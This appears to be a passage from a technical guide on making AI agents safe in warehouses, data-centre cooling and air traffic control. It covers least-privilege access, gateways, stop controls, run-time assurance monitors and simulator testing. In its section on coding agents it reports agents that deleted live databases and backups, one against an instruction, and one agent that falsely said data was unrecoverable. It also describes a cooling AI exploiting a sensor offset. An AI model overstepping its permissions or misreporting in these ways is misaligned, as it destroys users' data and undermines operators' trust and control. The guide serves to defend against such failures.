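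In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap set out principles and plans for in-flight systems but no approval requirements. It is now mainly of historical interest. The FAA placed it within a national policy set by a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still described the guidance published by the FAA and EASA as initial.

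Two of the roadmap's ideas remain useful. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use and needs its own safety methods. It also holds the designer responsible for the system's behaviour and advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because that can obscure who is responsible.

### Building on a model the company cannot inspect

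Learning assurance is hardest to apply when a company builds its agent on a general-purpose language model bought from a vendor. The vendor chose the training data and usually does not disclose all of it, so the company cannot show that the data represents its own operation or be sure that the data did not include its test questions.

Suppose the warehouse buys such a model to read maintenance crews' notes for the dispatch agent. Suppose also that crews write 200 notes a day and the model misreads 1 in 500 as permission to reopen an aisle. That is one dangerous error every two and a half days on average. The company has four main ways to deal with the risk.

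The company can ask the model's vendor for evidence, such as test results, known weaknesses and a record of changes between versions. This takes little effort and helps rule out unsuitable models. But a good score on general reading tests is weak evidence that a model will understand "aisle 7 done by noon", and the company usually cannot check how the vendor obtained the score.

Testing the whole system gives more relevant evidence. The company can take real notes from its records, have two experienced workers agree on what each one means, and run them through the complete agent. This also catches faults between the parts, such as when the model reads a note correctly but the agent closes the wrong aisle. The test can still miss rare errors. If an error occurs in 1 of every 500 notes, a test of 200 notes has about a two-in-three chance of missing it.

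Narrowing the task removes some errors. The company could let the model report that an aisle is closed or that a note is unclear, but leave all reopening to staff. The model could then not reopen an aisle by misreading a note. It could still overlook a closure, so the company might also have crews close an aisle by scanning a code at its entrance, which would remove the need for a language model in that job.

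The fourth option is to check the output independently. Before a vehicle enters an aisle, a conventional program could check a gate sensor, which does not depend on the note. A second language model would be a weaker check if it were given the same note, because both models could get the same phrase wrong. A person can also check an output, given enough time and information.

If an error could injure someone, the company should narrow the task and check the output independently, because these controls can prevent harm even when the model is wrong. The company can then test the whole system to find out how often the model makes mistakes and whether the checks catch them. Vendor evidence is most useful for deciding which models to test. If the company can neither narrow the task enough nor check the result, it should use conventional automation or train a smaller model on data it can inspect.

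### What EASA's texts allow for language models

EASA has not yet published a settled way for a company to get a language model it has bought approved for safety-related work. Issue 02 includes language models in the agency's long-term plans, but the guidance in it covers only machine learning and deep learning in general. NPA 2025-07 leaves generative AI, which includes language models, for a later extension.

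Issue 03 appears to go further. According to mefby's unofficial summary of the opening chapters, the draft covers language models and would allow off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their tasks are and careful evaluation of their performance. EASA did not mention language models in its announcement of the draft, so a company should check the full text before planning a product around this permission.

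For now, a language model is easier to justify in aviation when its work is far from live control and someone can check it. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) proposes one such tool, which helps engineers work with certification documents. Its design includes a concept for making the data and model transparent to meet EASA's demands.

### Controlling every change

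The remaining controls suit any agent and do not require access to the model's training data.

A vendor may offer a model under a general name, such as "latest", and later put a different model behind that name. Developers should request a fixed, dated version instead. They should also save the model version, prompts (the developers' written instructions to the model), settings and connected software together as one numbered release. If release 15 fails, the company can then restore all of release 14 and avoid an untested mixture of the two. Even a fixed version needs repeated tests, because its answers can vary.

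Prompts and tool definitions need the same review as program code. A tool definition specifies which command the model can use and what information to supply with it. Suppose the dispatch agent has a tool called "set aisle status", which accepts "open" or "closed". Even if the prompt forbids choosing "open", the model can still do so. A tool called "close aisle" has no such option. At least one reviewer should know the warehouse well enough to notice the difference, and authors should not approve their own changes.

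Developers also need separate credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give software access to other systems). An agent under development should connect to a copy of the warehouse system and have no credentials for the live one. This control often fails when someone copies a settings file from the live system to save time, so the live system should also refuse all connections from the development network. Developers can confirm that it does by sending it a harmless command before they start.

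After every change, even a small one to a prompt, the team should run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change has not broken anything. Prompt changes need testing because one new sentence can alter how a language model responds to the rest of the prompt. The same tests will be useful for updates after go-live.

The team should compare results for each hazard as well as in total. In an invented example, developers run each of 300 maintenance notes through the agent ten times. The old release makes 30 errors, all of which keep an open aisle closed and cause delays. The new release makes only 12, but two of them reopen a closed aisle. The company should reject the new release even though it is more accurate overall. The team should turn each fault it finds into a new test. It should also hide some tests from the people who write the prompts, who might otherwise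 adjust the wording to suit little beyond the known cases.

### Contract terms for bought systems

A company can lose control of its agent through a supplier's update, or end up with AI it didn't choose when a vendor adds an AI feature to existing conveyor or cooling software. The company has the most power to prevent either before it signs the contract.

| Subject | What the contract should require | How the company can check |
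|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | A list of every AI feature, the model behind it and the systems it can control | Compare the list with the access that each feature has |
| Changes | Notice before any change to a model or AI feature, with time to test it | Ask for the notices from the past year |
| Withdrawal | A date until which the fixed version will stay available | Compare the notice period with the time a full retest takes |
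| Faults | Prompt reports of serious errors found by the vendor or other customers | Name a contact and rehearse a report |
| Data | Limits on storing the company's data or using it for training | Review the account settings and any independent audit |
| Switching off | A way to disable each AI feature while the basic equipment keeps working | Switch it off during acceptance tests |

Notice periods need to be at least as long as a full retest. If a retest takes six weeks, 30 days' notice would force the company either to run an untested version or to stop using the agent.

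Vendors may resist disclosure because they want to protect trade secrets. The company can offer confidentiality or accept a review by an independent assessor. If the vendor still refuses to say which model a product uses or when it changes, the company should use that product only where an error would do little harm.

The company should test the off switch under realistic load, because AI features can share parts with other functions. Switching off a cooling agent might also stop the program that collects temperature readings, and the alarms would then fail without anyone noticing. The test should confirm that the conventional controller takes over, that alarms still sound, and that the AI feature stays off after a restart and the vendor's next update.

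## Technical limits on what the agent can do

A guardrail is a control that limits what an agent can do, whatever its model outputs. For example, a database can be set to reject every delete command from the agent's account. An instruction in a prompt is not a guardrail, because a language model can fail to follow it.

The outermost guardrails limit which systems the agent can reach, and the inner ones check each command before it takes effect. A company needs both, because a permitted command can still do harm if the agent issues it at the wrong moment.

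### Access to other systems

The agent needs its own account, which no person or other program shares. If the hypothetical dispatch agent logs in as the shift manager, it can do everything the manager can, including reopening a closed aisle. The logs would also record both the agent's and the manager's actions under the manager's name. CISA asks companies to log the AI under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can trace its decisions.

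The agent's account should have only the permissions its task needs. The hypothetical cooling agent needs to read temperatures and server load and to write set points. If it tries to switch off a chiller or silence an alarm, the building management system should reject the command. Credentials can also expire after an hour or work only from the agent's own server, which makes them less useful if they leak.

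Some products make this difficult because they offer only two levels of access, reading everything or controlling everything. The company can then put a gateway, a small conventional program, between the agent and the product. The gateway holds the powerful credential and passes on only commands on an approved list. The company should also search every folder the agent can read for forgotten passwords and keys, because the agent may use them to finish its task.

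The design of the OT network can also limit the agent. CISA prefers designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI, and the AI has no standing connection back in. For example, a server inside a cooling plant's network could copy temperatures every minute to a staging server, where the agent would read them. An intruder who took over the agent could see the temperatures but could not reach the pumps.

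This arrangement suits an agent that only gives advice. An agent that sends set points needs a connection into the plant, which should be as narrow as possible, such as a single channel that accepts only set points. CISA advises companies to limit AI's active control of OT without a person in the loop. A company that allows such control anyway should have a conventional controller inside the plant check every incoming set point.

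### Checks on each action

A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can foresee every harmful command. Each permitted action needs a range of allowed values, and many also need a limit on how often or how fast the setting may change. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that was allowed to change 12 settings. It could set a chiller's water temperature only between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C). Another limit stopped chillers from switching on or off more than once every two hours.

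Small permitted changes can add up. An agent that may raise a set point by 0.5 °C every five minutes could raise it by 6 °C in an hour, so the total change needs a limit too. Similarly, if a repair agent may restart only one server in a rack every ten minutes, a wrong diagnosis cannot take down the whole rack before anyone has time to react.

Conditions can also change between the agent's decision and its action. AWS's outage of October 2025 shows the danger, although conventional automation caused it. By AWS's account, several programs were applying plans for the network addresses of its DynamoDB database service. One program confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but was then badly delayed. Meanwhile, another program installed an even newer plan. The delayed program overwrote that plan with its own older one, which a clean-up routine then deleted, leaving the service with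 no addresses. Checking the plan's age again at the moment of overwriting would have prevented this.

A gateway can make that check for an agent if each version of the information has a number. Suppose the dispatch agent sends vehicle 12 to aisle 7 using closure list 86, but list 87 has already arrived. The gateway rejects the job because the list number is out of date. It must compare the numbers and release the job in a single step, or another update could arrive in between. The locked gate is still necessary because a crew may enter the aisle before anyone updates the list.

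A person should approve any action that the company cannot undo, such as permanently deleting customer records. The gateway should hold the command, show the approver what it will affect, and run only that command once it is approved. Approval requests should be rare, because supervisors who receive too many may approve them without reading them. Engineers can often avoid the request by making the action reversible. For example, a delete command could hide the records for seven days before erasing them.

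Access to data backups must require credentials that the agent does not have, otherwise the agent could destroy the data and every copy. Staff should also practise restoring the data, because a backup that takes three days to load will not help an airline that needs tonight's crew roster.

Finally, the company needs a stop control that works without the agent's cooperation. Typing "stop" to a language-model agent only gives it another instruction. A reliable stop control revokes the agent's credentials, blocks its commands at the gateway and cancels any that are waiting in a queue. The agent must have no permission to change any part of this control.

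A company that stops an agent also needs another way to run the process. CISA wants every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual operation. It tells companies to set thresholds for making that switch, such as a fall in the AI's performance, and to make sure their safety and incident procedures include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI.

### Losses caused by coding agents

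In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands, had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. The agent also incorrectly told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin's instruction did not prevent the deletion because the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. If its credentials had worked only on a development copy, it could not have deleted the live data. Replit later said it would automatically separate customers' development and live databases.

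Press reports in early 2026 linked Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to an interruption of an AWS service in December 2025. Kiro had reportedly deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed the access settings, not the AI. Even if Amazon is right, narrower permissions or a gateway that held the deletion for approval would have prevented the interruption.

Also in 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups using an access token for Railway, a cloud hosting service. The token, a credential that software uses in place of a password, allowed far more than the task required. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion. Keeping the backups under separate credentials would have preserved a copy of the data even after the agent deleted the live database.

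A failure rate cannot be calculated from these cases because there is no count of the tasks that agents completed safely. But the access controls that companies already use for staff and conventional software would have prevented much of the damage.

### Run-time assurance

In physical systems, a command can be within every permitted range and still leave too little time to prevent an accident. Run-time assurance addresses this with a simple, verified monitor that checks a complex controller as it runs and switches to a backup controller before the system breaks a limit.

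The Simplex architecture is the basic design. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the term to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and credit Sha with the idea of using "simplicity to control complexity". In this design, a monitor predicts the system's state one step after the agent's proposed action. Under the rule in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the monitor passes the action on unchanged if that state is safe, and otherwise sends the backup controller's action.

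The hard part is deciding which states are safe, because a system can be within its limits but already unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time. The monitor should therefore accept an action only if the backup controller could still keep the system within its limits afterwards.

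Whether a monitor can stop a vehicle in time depends on the vehicle's stopping distance, which is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate. For example, a hypothetical warehouse vehicle that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but 8 metres to stop from 4. If the vehicle is 5 metres from a locked gate, the monitor can stop it before the gate at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

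For the invented cooling agent, the handover calculation must also include the time between readings. Keep the 27 °C limit and the warming rate of 0.5 °C a minute, but suppose that the backup controller takes three minutes to act and the monitor reads the temperature once a minute:

switching temperature = 27 − 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 25 °C

The extra minute matters because the air temperature may be just below the threshold at one reading. Suppose the monitor reads 24.9 °C and does nothing. A minute later it reads 25.4 °C and switches to the backup, and the air reaches 26.9 °C before the backup takes effect. If the threshold were 26 °C, the air would pass the limit even if the monitor switched at exactly that temperature.

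The calculation must use the fastest warming rate that a fault or the agent's permitted actions could cause. If the agent could warm the air by 1 °C a minute, the threshold would fall to 23 °C, which might be too low for normal operation. Tighter limits on the agent's actions can therefore let the monitor intervene less often. The threshold also depends on the condition of the backup. If a chiller is out for repair and the backup needs six minutes, the threshold becomes 23.5 °C at the original warming rate.

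Engineers can calculate the safe region in advance, as in the cooling example, or have the monitor simulate a recovery from the current state as the system runs. Simulation works better for complex systems and changing surroundings, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions can become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) simulates the path an F-16 would follow in a recovery, and takes over when that path would meet the terrain or a safety margin above it. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case the system took over from a person, but the same design can work with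 an AI agent because the monitor does not depend on how the pilot or agent makes its choices.

Rapid switching between the agent and its backup, which engineers call chatter, can wear out equipment. A latched monitor prevents this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a set time or a supervisor's approval.

Run-time assurance works best where engineers can use physics to predict the effect of an action. A rostering agent has no equivalent of a warming rate or a stopping distance. The rule about recovery still applies to some of its actions. For example, a deleted roster can be recovered only if there is a tested backup that the agent cannot access.

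### The aircraft standard, ASTM F3269

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) applies run-time assurance to aircraft. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones but says it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems. It could help a manufacturer gain approval for a complex function that cannot be certified by conventional methods, or use a bought component whose source code is unavailable.

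Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision that led to this edition, describe its main parts. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, and a switch hands control to the backup, which they call a recovery function. These parts must meet the assurance level the agent's job requires. A weakly tested monitor therefore cannot justify giving a critical job to an unproven model.

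The designer must also show coverage, meaning that in all conditions where the agent may operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designer must fill the gap or forbid the agent to operate in those conditions. Suppose the cooling agent's operational domain includes outdoor temperatures up to 35 °C, but engineers have proved the conventional controller only up to 32 °C. The company must then improve that controller or stop using the agent above 32 °C.

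A person can be the recovery function. In one of the standard's examples, an automatic recovery function backs up a machine-learning autopilot, and the pilot backs up both. A human backup needs enough time to notice the problem and act, so in the earlier example, a night guard who checks the cooling plant every hour could not fill the role.

Companies can update the agent without repeating all the approval work, because the monitor and backup stay the same. But an update that lets the agent change settings faster could invalidate the monitor's threshold. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

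### Cooling control at Google and two other sites

Google and its AI company DeepMind began with an advisory system for data-centre cooling and later let a successor control the equipment directly. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory version, in which neural networks used records from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other neural networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended settings would stay within operating limits.

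Engineers tested the system in a live data centre by turning its recommendations on and off. Cooling used 40 per cent less energy with them on, and PUE overhead, which is the energy used by everything except the computers, fell by 15 per cent. A PUE of 1.20, for example, would fall to 1.17. The published graph covers one typical day of testing, so it does not show how the savings varied over a year.

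Operators said carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system in which the AI sent settings to the data centre every five minutes. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the AI managed cooling at several sites "all by itself". According to Gamble and Gao, operators still supervised it and could take back control at any time.

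The table lists the eight safety mechanisms that Google published, with the likely purpose of each.

| Mechanism | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Actions based on predictions in which the model has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Unsafe settings from the cloud, which the local control system checks again |
| Continuous monitoring | A breach of a safety limit that nobody notices |
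| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A breach that continues until staff respond |
| Smooth transfer | Sudden changes to equipment during a handover |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | A lost connection that leaves old settings in place |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | A loss of cooling control when the AI is off |
| Human override | AI control that continues against an operator's judgement |

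Google says its failover acts when the AI system violates a safety constraint, whereas a Simplex monitor acts early enough to prevent the violation. Google's approach is safe if the constraints leave enough margin before damage occurs, but the company did not publish those margins.

Savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months. Google measured this system against past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the savings. The 30 per cent figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 40 per cent from the earlier on-off test.

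Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, tested a similar controller at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 limits on its actions. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and whether it would break any of 24 limits on later measurements, such as water temperature. The controller discarded combinations predicted to break a limit, using a wider safety margin where the networks' predictions differed more. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but 5 per cent of the time it tried a promising one whose predicted results were less certain.

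The controller could guarantee the 59 limits because it never proposed a setting outside them. It could meet the other 24 only if its predictions were right. In early versions, the networks learned to ignore the settings when making predictions, because they were trained on records from the conventional controller, which had rarely varied its settings. Engineers found this by changing one setting at a time, such as a chiller's temperature by 0.5 °F, and comparing the predicted effect with the one they expected.

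Control returned automatically to the conventional system if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Staff could also switch the AI off, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

To measure savings, the team alternated daily between the AI and the conventional controller, discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. This method gives better evidence than a comparison with past performance. Over three months at each site, the AI saved about 9 per cent of energy at the university and 13 per cent at the other building. The savings were smaller in hot weather with heavy demand, when the equipment had little spare capacity.

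Neither test shows that such control lasts for years or works at many sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two field experiments, not a broad, durable rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is. A controller needs guardrails whichever learning method it uses.

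### What the limits cost

Narrow limits reduce what an agent can achieve. Gamble and Gao say that Google deliberately restricted its system to a smaller operating range and accepted lower energy savings as a result. In a Simplex design, the agent can work only where engineers have proved that the backup can recover the system, so a cautious proof restricts even a good agent.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to reduce this drawback for mobile robots by switching among several backup controllers. They report that their design stayed safe when they introduced faults. A company that copied the design would have to verify more backup controllers and the switches between them.

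Another option is a safety filter, which changes the agent's action only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues say that these filters avoid chatter, or rapid switching between actions, but Jäger and colleagues list it as one of the filters' drawbacks. A company should therefore measure chatter on its own equipment before choosing a filter.

Limits can also conflict. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested sometimes had no permitted action, because staff had set limits that it could not satisfy at the same time. The team also found that the limits barred the AI from useful actions that the conventional controller was taking. Engineers relaxed some limits after investigating. A company that relaxes limits should repeat the hazard analysis for each one, because a limit that seems unnecessary on most days may guard against a rare fault.

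Stopping an agent unnecessarily interrupts its work and can also lead people to switch the safeguard off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch off Auto GCAS, which automatically steers an aircraft away from the ground. Its designers therefore ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. To find the right timing, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The resulting standard counted a recovery as a nuisance if it began 1.5 seconds or more before the last possible moment.

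The acceptable number of false stops depends on their consequences. If a conventional controller takes over the cooling, a false stop may waste only some electricity, so the company can set a cautious threshold. If a false stop creates a danger, as when a vehicle halts across a fire exit, the company should improve the monitor before making the threshold more cautious.

A monitor can also fail in the same way as the agent if both rely on the same sensor. Luo and colleagues found chiller sensors that read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the shared water supply. The limit at the main sensor was 45 °F, and the AI learned to set the chillers to 47 °F so that the main sensor would read exactly 45 °F. The team counted this as an improvement, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. But if that sensor read 2 °F too low, the water was actually 47 °F, and a monitor using the same sensor would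 not have detected the breach.

Checks for missing or implausible readings would not catch this error, because 45 °F is a normal temperature. The monitor needs a separate sensor, preferably with its own power supply and calibration schedule, and should raise an alarm when the two readings differ by more than their normal error. Until staff know which reading is right, the monitor should use the less favourable one, which for cooling is the higher temperature.

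## Testing in simulators and on recorded operations

CISA advises owners to test an AI system first on equipment set aside for tests, and to move it into the live operation for further tests only after sufficient testing elsewhere. Early tests can be simple so that developers can run them quickly and correct the agent between runs. Later tests should use more realistic equipment, including hardware in the loop, which connects real controllers to simulated machinery.

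A company can follow this advice in four stages.

| Stage | How it works | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent receives data from past operations, and testers compare its choices with what staff did | Misread notes, forbidden commands, poor single decisions | How the operation would have responded to a different action |
| Fast, simple simulation | A simplified model of the operation responds to each action | Errors that build up over many steps | Problems caused by anything the model leaves out |
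| Digital twin | A simulation of one real operation responds, using that operation's data | Problems specific to the site, its traffic and its procedures | Faults in the real controllers and network |
| Hardware in the loop | Real controllers carry out the agent's commands on simulated machinery | Delays, incompatible messages, failed handovers | Wear in the real machinery, and how staff behave |

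### Replay and fast simulation

Suppose a recording shows that warehouse staff sent vehicle 12 to aisle 3, but the dispatch agent being tested would have sent vehicle 9. From then on, both vehicles in the recording are in places where the agent would not have put them. Testers can judge that one decision, but they must reset the agent to the recorded situation before judging the next. They also shouldn't count every difference as an error. Instead, experienced dispatchers can compare the two choices without knowing which one came from the agent.

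A replay must also deliver each piece of data at the time it originally arrived. In the earlier example, news of a closed aisle reached the agent five minutes late. A replay sorted by the time of closure would deliver that news too early, and the agent would then pass a test that it might fail in live work. Recordings may also contain private or sensitive details, and CISA advises against exposing production data in test systems. The company should therefore remove workers' names from maintenance notes before using them in tests.

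A fast simulation can follow the consequences of a decision through a whole shift. Even a crude model, with vehicles moving along aisles at fixed speeds, can show that the agent gradually sends too many of them to one corner of the building. Such a model would not show that a heavily loaded vehicle takes longer to stop.

Language-model agents limit how fast a simulation can run. The dispatch agent assigns 600 jobs an hour. If its model took three seconds per job, one simulated hour would take at least 30 minutes to run, however fast the simulator was. Testers can run many copies side by side, but they should budget for the cost.

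### Project Bluebird's digital twin

In the United Kingdom, the air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter are testing AI agents for air traffic control, using only simulated aircraft. More than 40 experts work on the project, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*. The agents choose each aircraft's heading, height and speed, so their task is more dangerous than that of the invented flow agent, which only proposes delays and routes.

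The project's digital twin covers the airspace of the London Area Control Centre, which controllers divide into 32 basic sectors. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin combines replay with simulation. It uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including flight plans, controllers' instructions and radar positions about every six seconds. Testers choose which sectors the agent will control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths, but once an aircraft comes under the control of a chosen sector, the twin simulates it so it can respond to the agent.

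Within the chosen sectors, this removes the main weakness of replay. Outside them, recorded aircraft still can't react, so testers could not use the twin to see how controllers in a neighbouring sector would cope with an aircraft the agent handed over at the wrong height. Testers can fill this gap by having people control the neighbouring sector in the twin.

The twin also varies how aircraft fly, because real aircraft of the same type climb and descend differently depending on weight, airline procedures and the pilot's timing. It draws each simulated flight from a range of plausible ones, and a simulated pilot can take time to follow an instruction. The agent receives a wind forecast but not the "true" wind in which the simulated aircraft fly. Pepper and colleagues explain that agents trained on identical, perfectly predictable flights can learn those exact paths and then do poorly with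 real traffic.

The twin runs at about 10 times real speed for the whole London area, 50 times for a single sector and up to 200 times for the simplest scenarios. At 50 times real speed, a half-hour exercise takes 36 seconds.

### Assessing agents as trainee controllers

The project assessed its agents against the standards for new human controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapted a five-month NATS course that follows the UK regulator's training requirements. Developers could practise on about 30 exercises but, like real trainees, could not see the exam exercises in advance.

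In each exam, an agent controlled three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched. The instructor graded each competency on a four-point scale and explained the grades in a report. A separate assessor then read all the reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The team left out radio communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake. It also fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so the agents had to meet them but did not have to negotiate them.

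Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the exam. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers. Falcon searches for efficient paths that keep aircraft apart and bring them to their agreed exit points. The project has also built agents that use reinforcement learning, but the published exam results cover only Hawk and Falcon, so they give little evidence of how a learned agent would perform.

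| Agent and exam | Judged satisfactory | Judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency, so neither agent passed. The assessors' comments on safety recorded no aircraft coming closer than the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. The agents failed because they did not *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. For example, a controller can stop one aircraft's climb 1,000 feet below another until their paths have crossed. An agent that lets the aircraft keep climbing because it predicts they will pass 6 miles apart has not ensured separation,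 because it is relying on its forecast. Assessors noted six such failures by Hawk, as well as one unsafe instruction.

An automatic count of separation losses would have given both agents a perfect safety score. Similarly, a warehouse operator that counts only collisions would miss a dispatch agent that repeatedly sends vehicles towards people and relies on the brakes.

Hawk improved because its developers made changes in response to the written reports. For instance, it missed several agreed exit heights in January but met them all in August. However, the second exam appears to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

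Expert grades also need checking. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which is far above chance and no worse for agents than for people. This supports using instructors as judges, but the agreement is low enough that a company should not rely on one instructor's grade.

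One agent's result also depended on computing speed. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to make the agent plan less far ahead so that it could keep up with a real-time exam. He attributes its failure to processing power, not to its method. The agent was probably Falcon, since Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next instruction. Carvell and colleagues report no second exam for Falcon that would test Cannon's explanation.

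Working controllers have since watched both agents in the simulator and commented aloud. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings that the controllers often thought the agents fell short of good controlling. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft as a threat to the one ahead, although the faster aircraft was catching up at only 12 knots. The controllers could spot this error because the display marked which aircraft Hawk was taking into account. Showing testers what an agent based a decision on can therefore help them find both a mistake and its cause.

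The project's next major test is a shadow-mode trial, in which the agent receives live data but its instructions reach only simulated aircraft. Karp and Iannotta reported in *Aerospace America* that the team planned it for 2026. Project members still described the trial as an aim in a January 2026 paper on the twin's accuracy.

### Checking a simulator against reality

A good result in a simulator means little if the simulator is wrong. The basic check is to give the simulator the same starting conditions and actions as a real event, then compare its prediction with what happened.

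Project Bluebird first compared its twin with the simulator at the NATS training college. Carvell and colleagues gave the twin the instructions logged in trainees' sessions and measured how far each aircraft ended up from its logged position. Instructors set the acceptable error at 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically, because smaller errors were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. In the three exam exercises, between 92.1 and 100 per cent of aircraft stayed within those limits. The team examined the others by hand to confirm that their errors had not created or removed a conflict.

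This was a sensible way to set a limit because it started from the decisions the simulator had to test, but it only compared one simulator with another. To test the twin on real traffic, Pepper and colleagues used a week of flights from July 2019 and compared its most likely prediction with that of BADA, an industry-standard aircraft performance model. The table gives average errors for descending Boeing 737-800s.

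| Quantity | Digital twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 17 knots | 23 knots |
| Rate of descent | 566 feet a minute | 1,009 feet a minute |

The twin was clearly better, but its errors were still large. An error of 566 feet a minute lasting two minutes would put the aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which is more than the minimum vertical separation. A single predicted path is therefore a poor basis for a safety test, and the twin's range of plausible flights matters more.

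To check that range, the team compared how long simulated and real 737-800s took to finish descending. The share of flights that had finished by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points between the two sets. No regulator has yet set a limit for this measure, so the figure cannot show that the twin is good enough.

When a simulator does not match reality, the first step is to find the source of the error. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) separates three possible sources in a digital twin: the incoming data, the twin's representation of that data, and its predictions. Replaying a flight without predicting anything tests the first two. If the replay is wrong, adjusting the prediction model would only hide the fault.

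For example, records sometimes list the instruction "descend when ready" as "descend now". A simulated aircraft would then descend too early even if the prediction model were perfect. The team uses radar data to see when the pilot began to descend and corrects the record.

Other errors come from things the simulator cannot represent. Bluebird's twin does not yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, so tests in it cannot show how an agent would handle one. It also treats an instruction to fly at a given speed "or greater" as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown that the twin is accurate enough for its intended use.

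If a company cannot correct an error, it should work out whether the error could change a test result. Suppose a data centre's simulator predicts that air will warm by 0.5 °C a minute after a cooling fault, but a controlled test at the plant measures 0.7 °C. In the earlier example, the monitor handed control to the backup at 25 °C, and the air stayed below its 27 °C limit. At the measured rate, it could reach 27.8 °C. The company would have to lower the handover temperature to 24.2 °C and repeat every test that relied on the old rate.

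When an error has no such simple correction, the company can test with a wider range of values, remove the affected conditions from the operational domain, or leave the question for tests on real equipment. After any adjustment to the simulator, it should check the result on records kept aside for this purpose, as developers do with a trained model.

People who do the work can find errors that measurements miss. Karp and Iannotta report that controllers who tried Bluebird's digital twin told its developers when an aircraft entered a sector at an unrealistic point or when a sector had the wrong shape.

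### Choosing scenarios

Dividing the operational domain into bands is a better starting point than testing on randomly chosen days, which mostly repeats ordinary work. For the invented cooling agent, testers could use eight bands of outdoor temperature, four bands of server load and three counts of working sensors (18, 19 and 20). These make 96 combinations, few enough to simulate them all. If the company has also limited load to 6 megawatts when it is hotter than 30 °C outside, three of these combinations are outside the domain, and in those the agent should hand control to the conventional controller.

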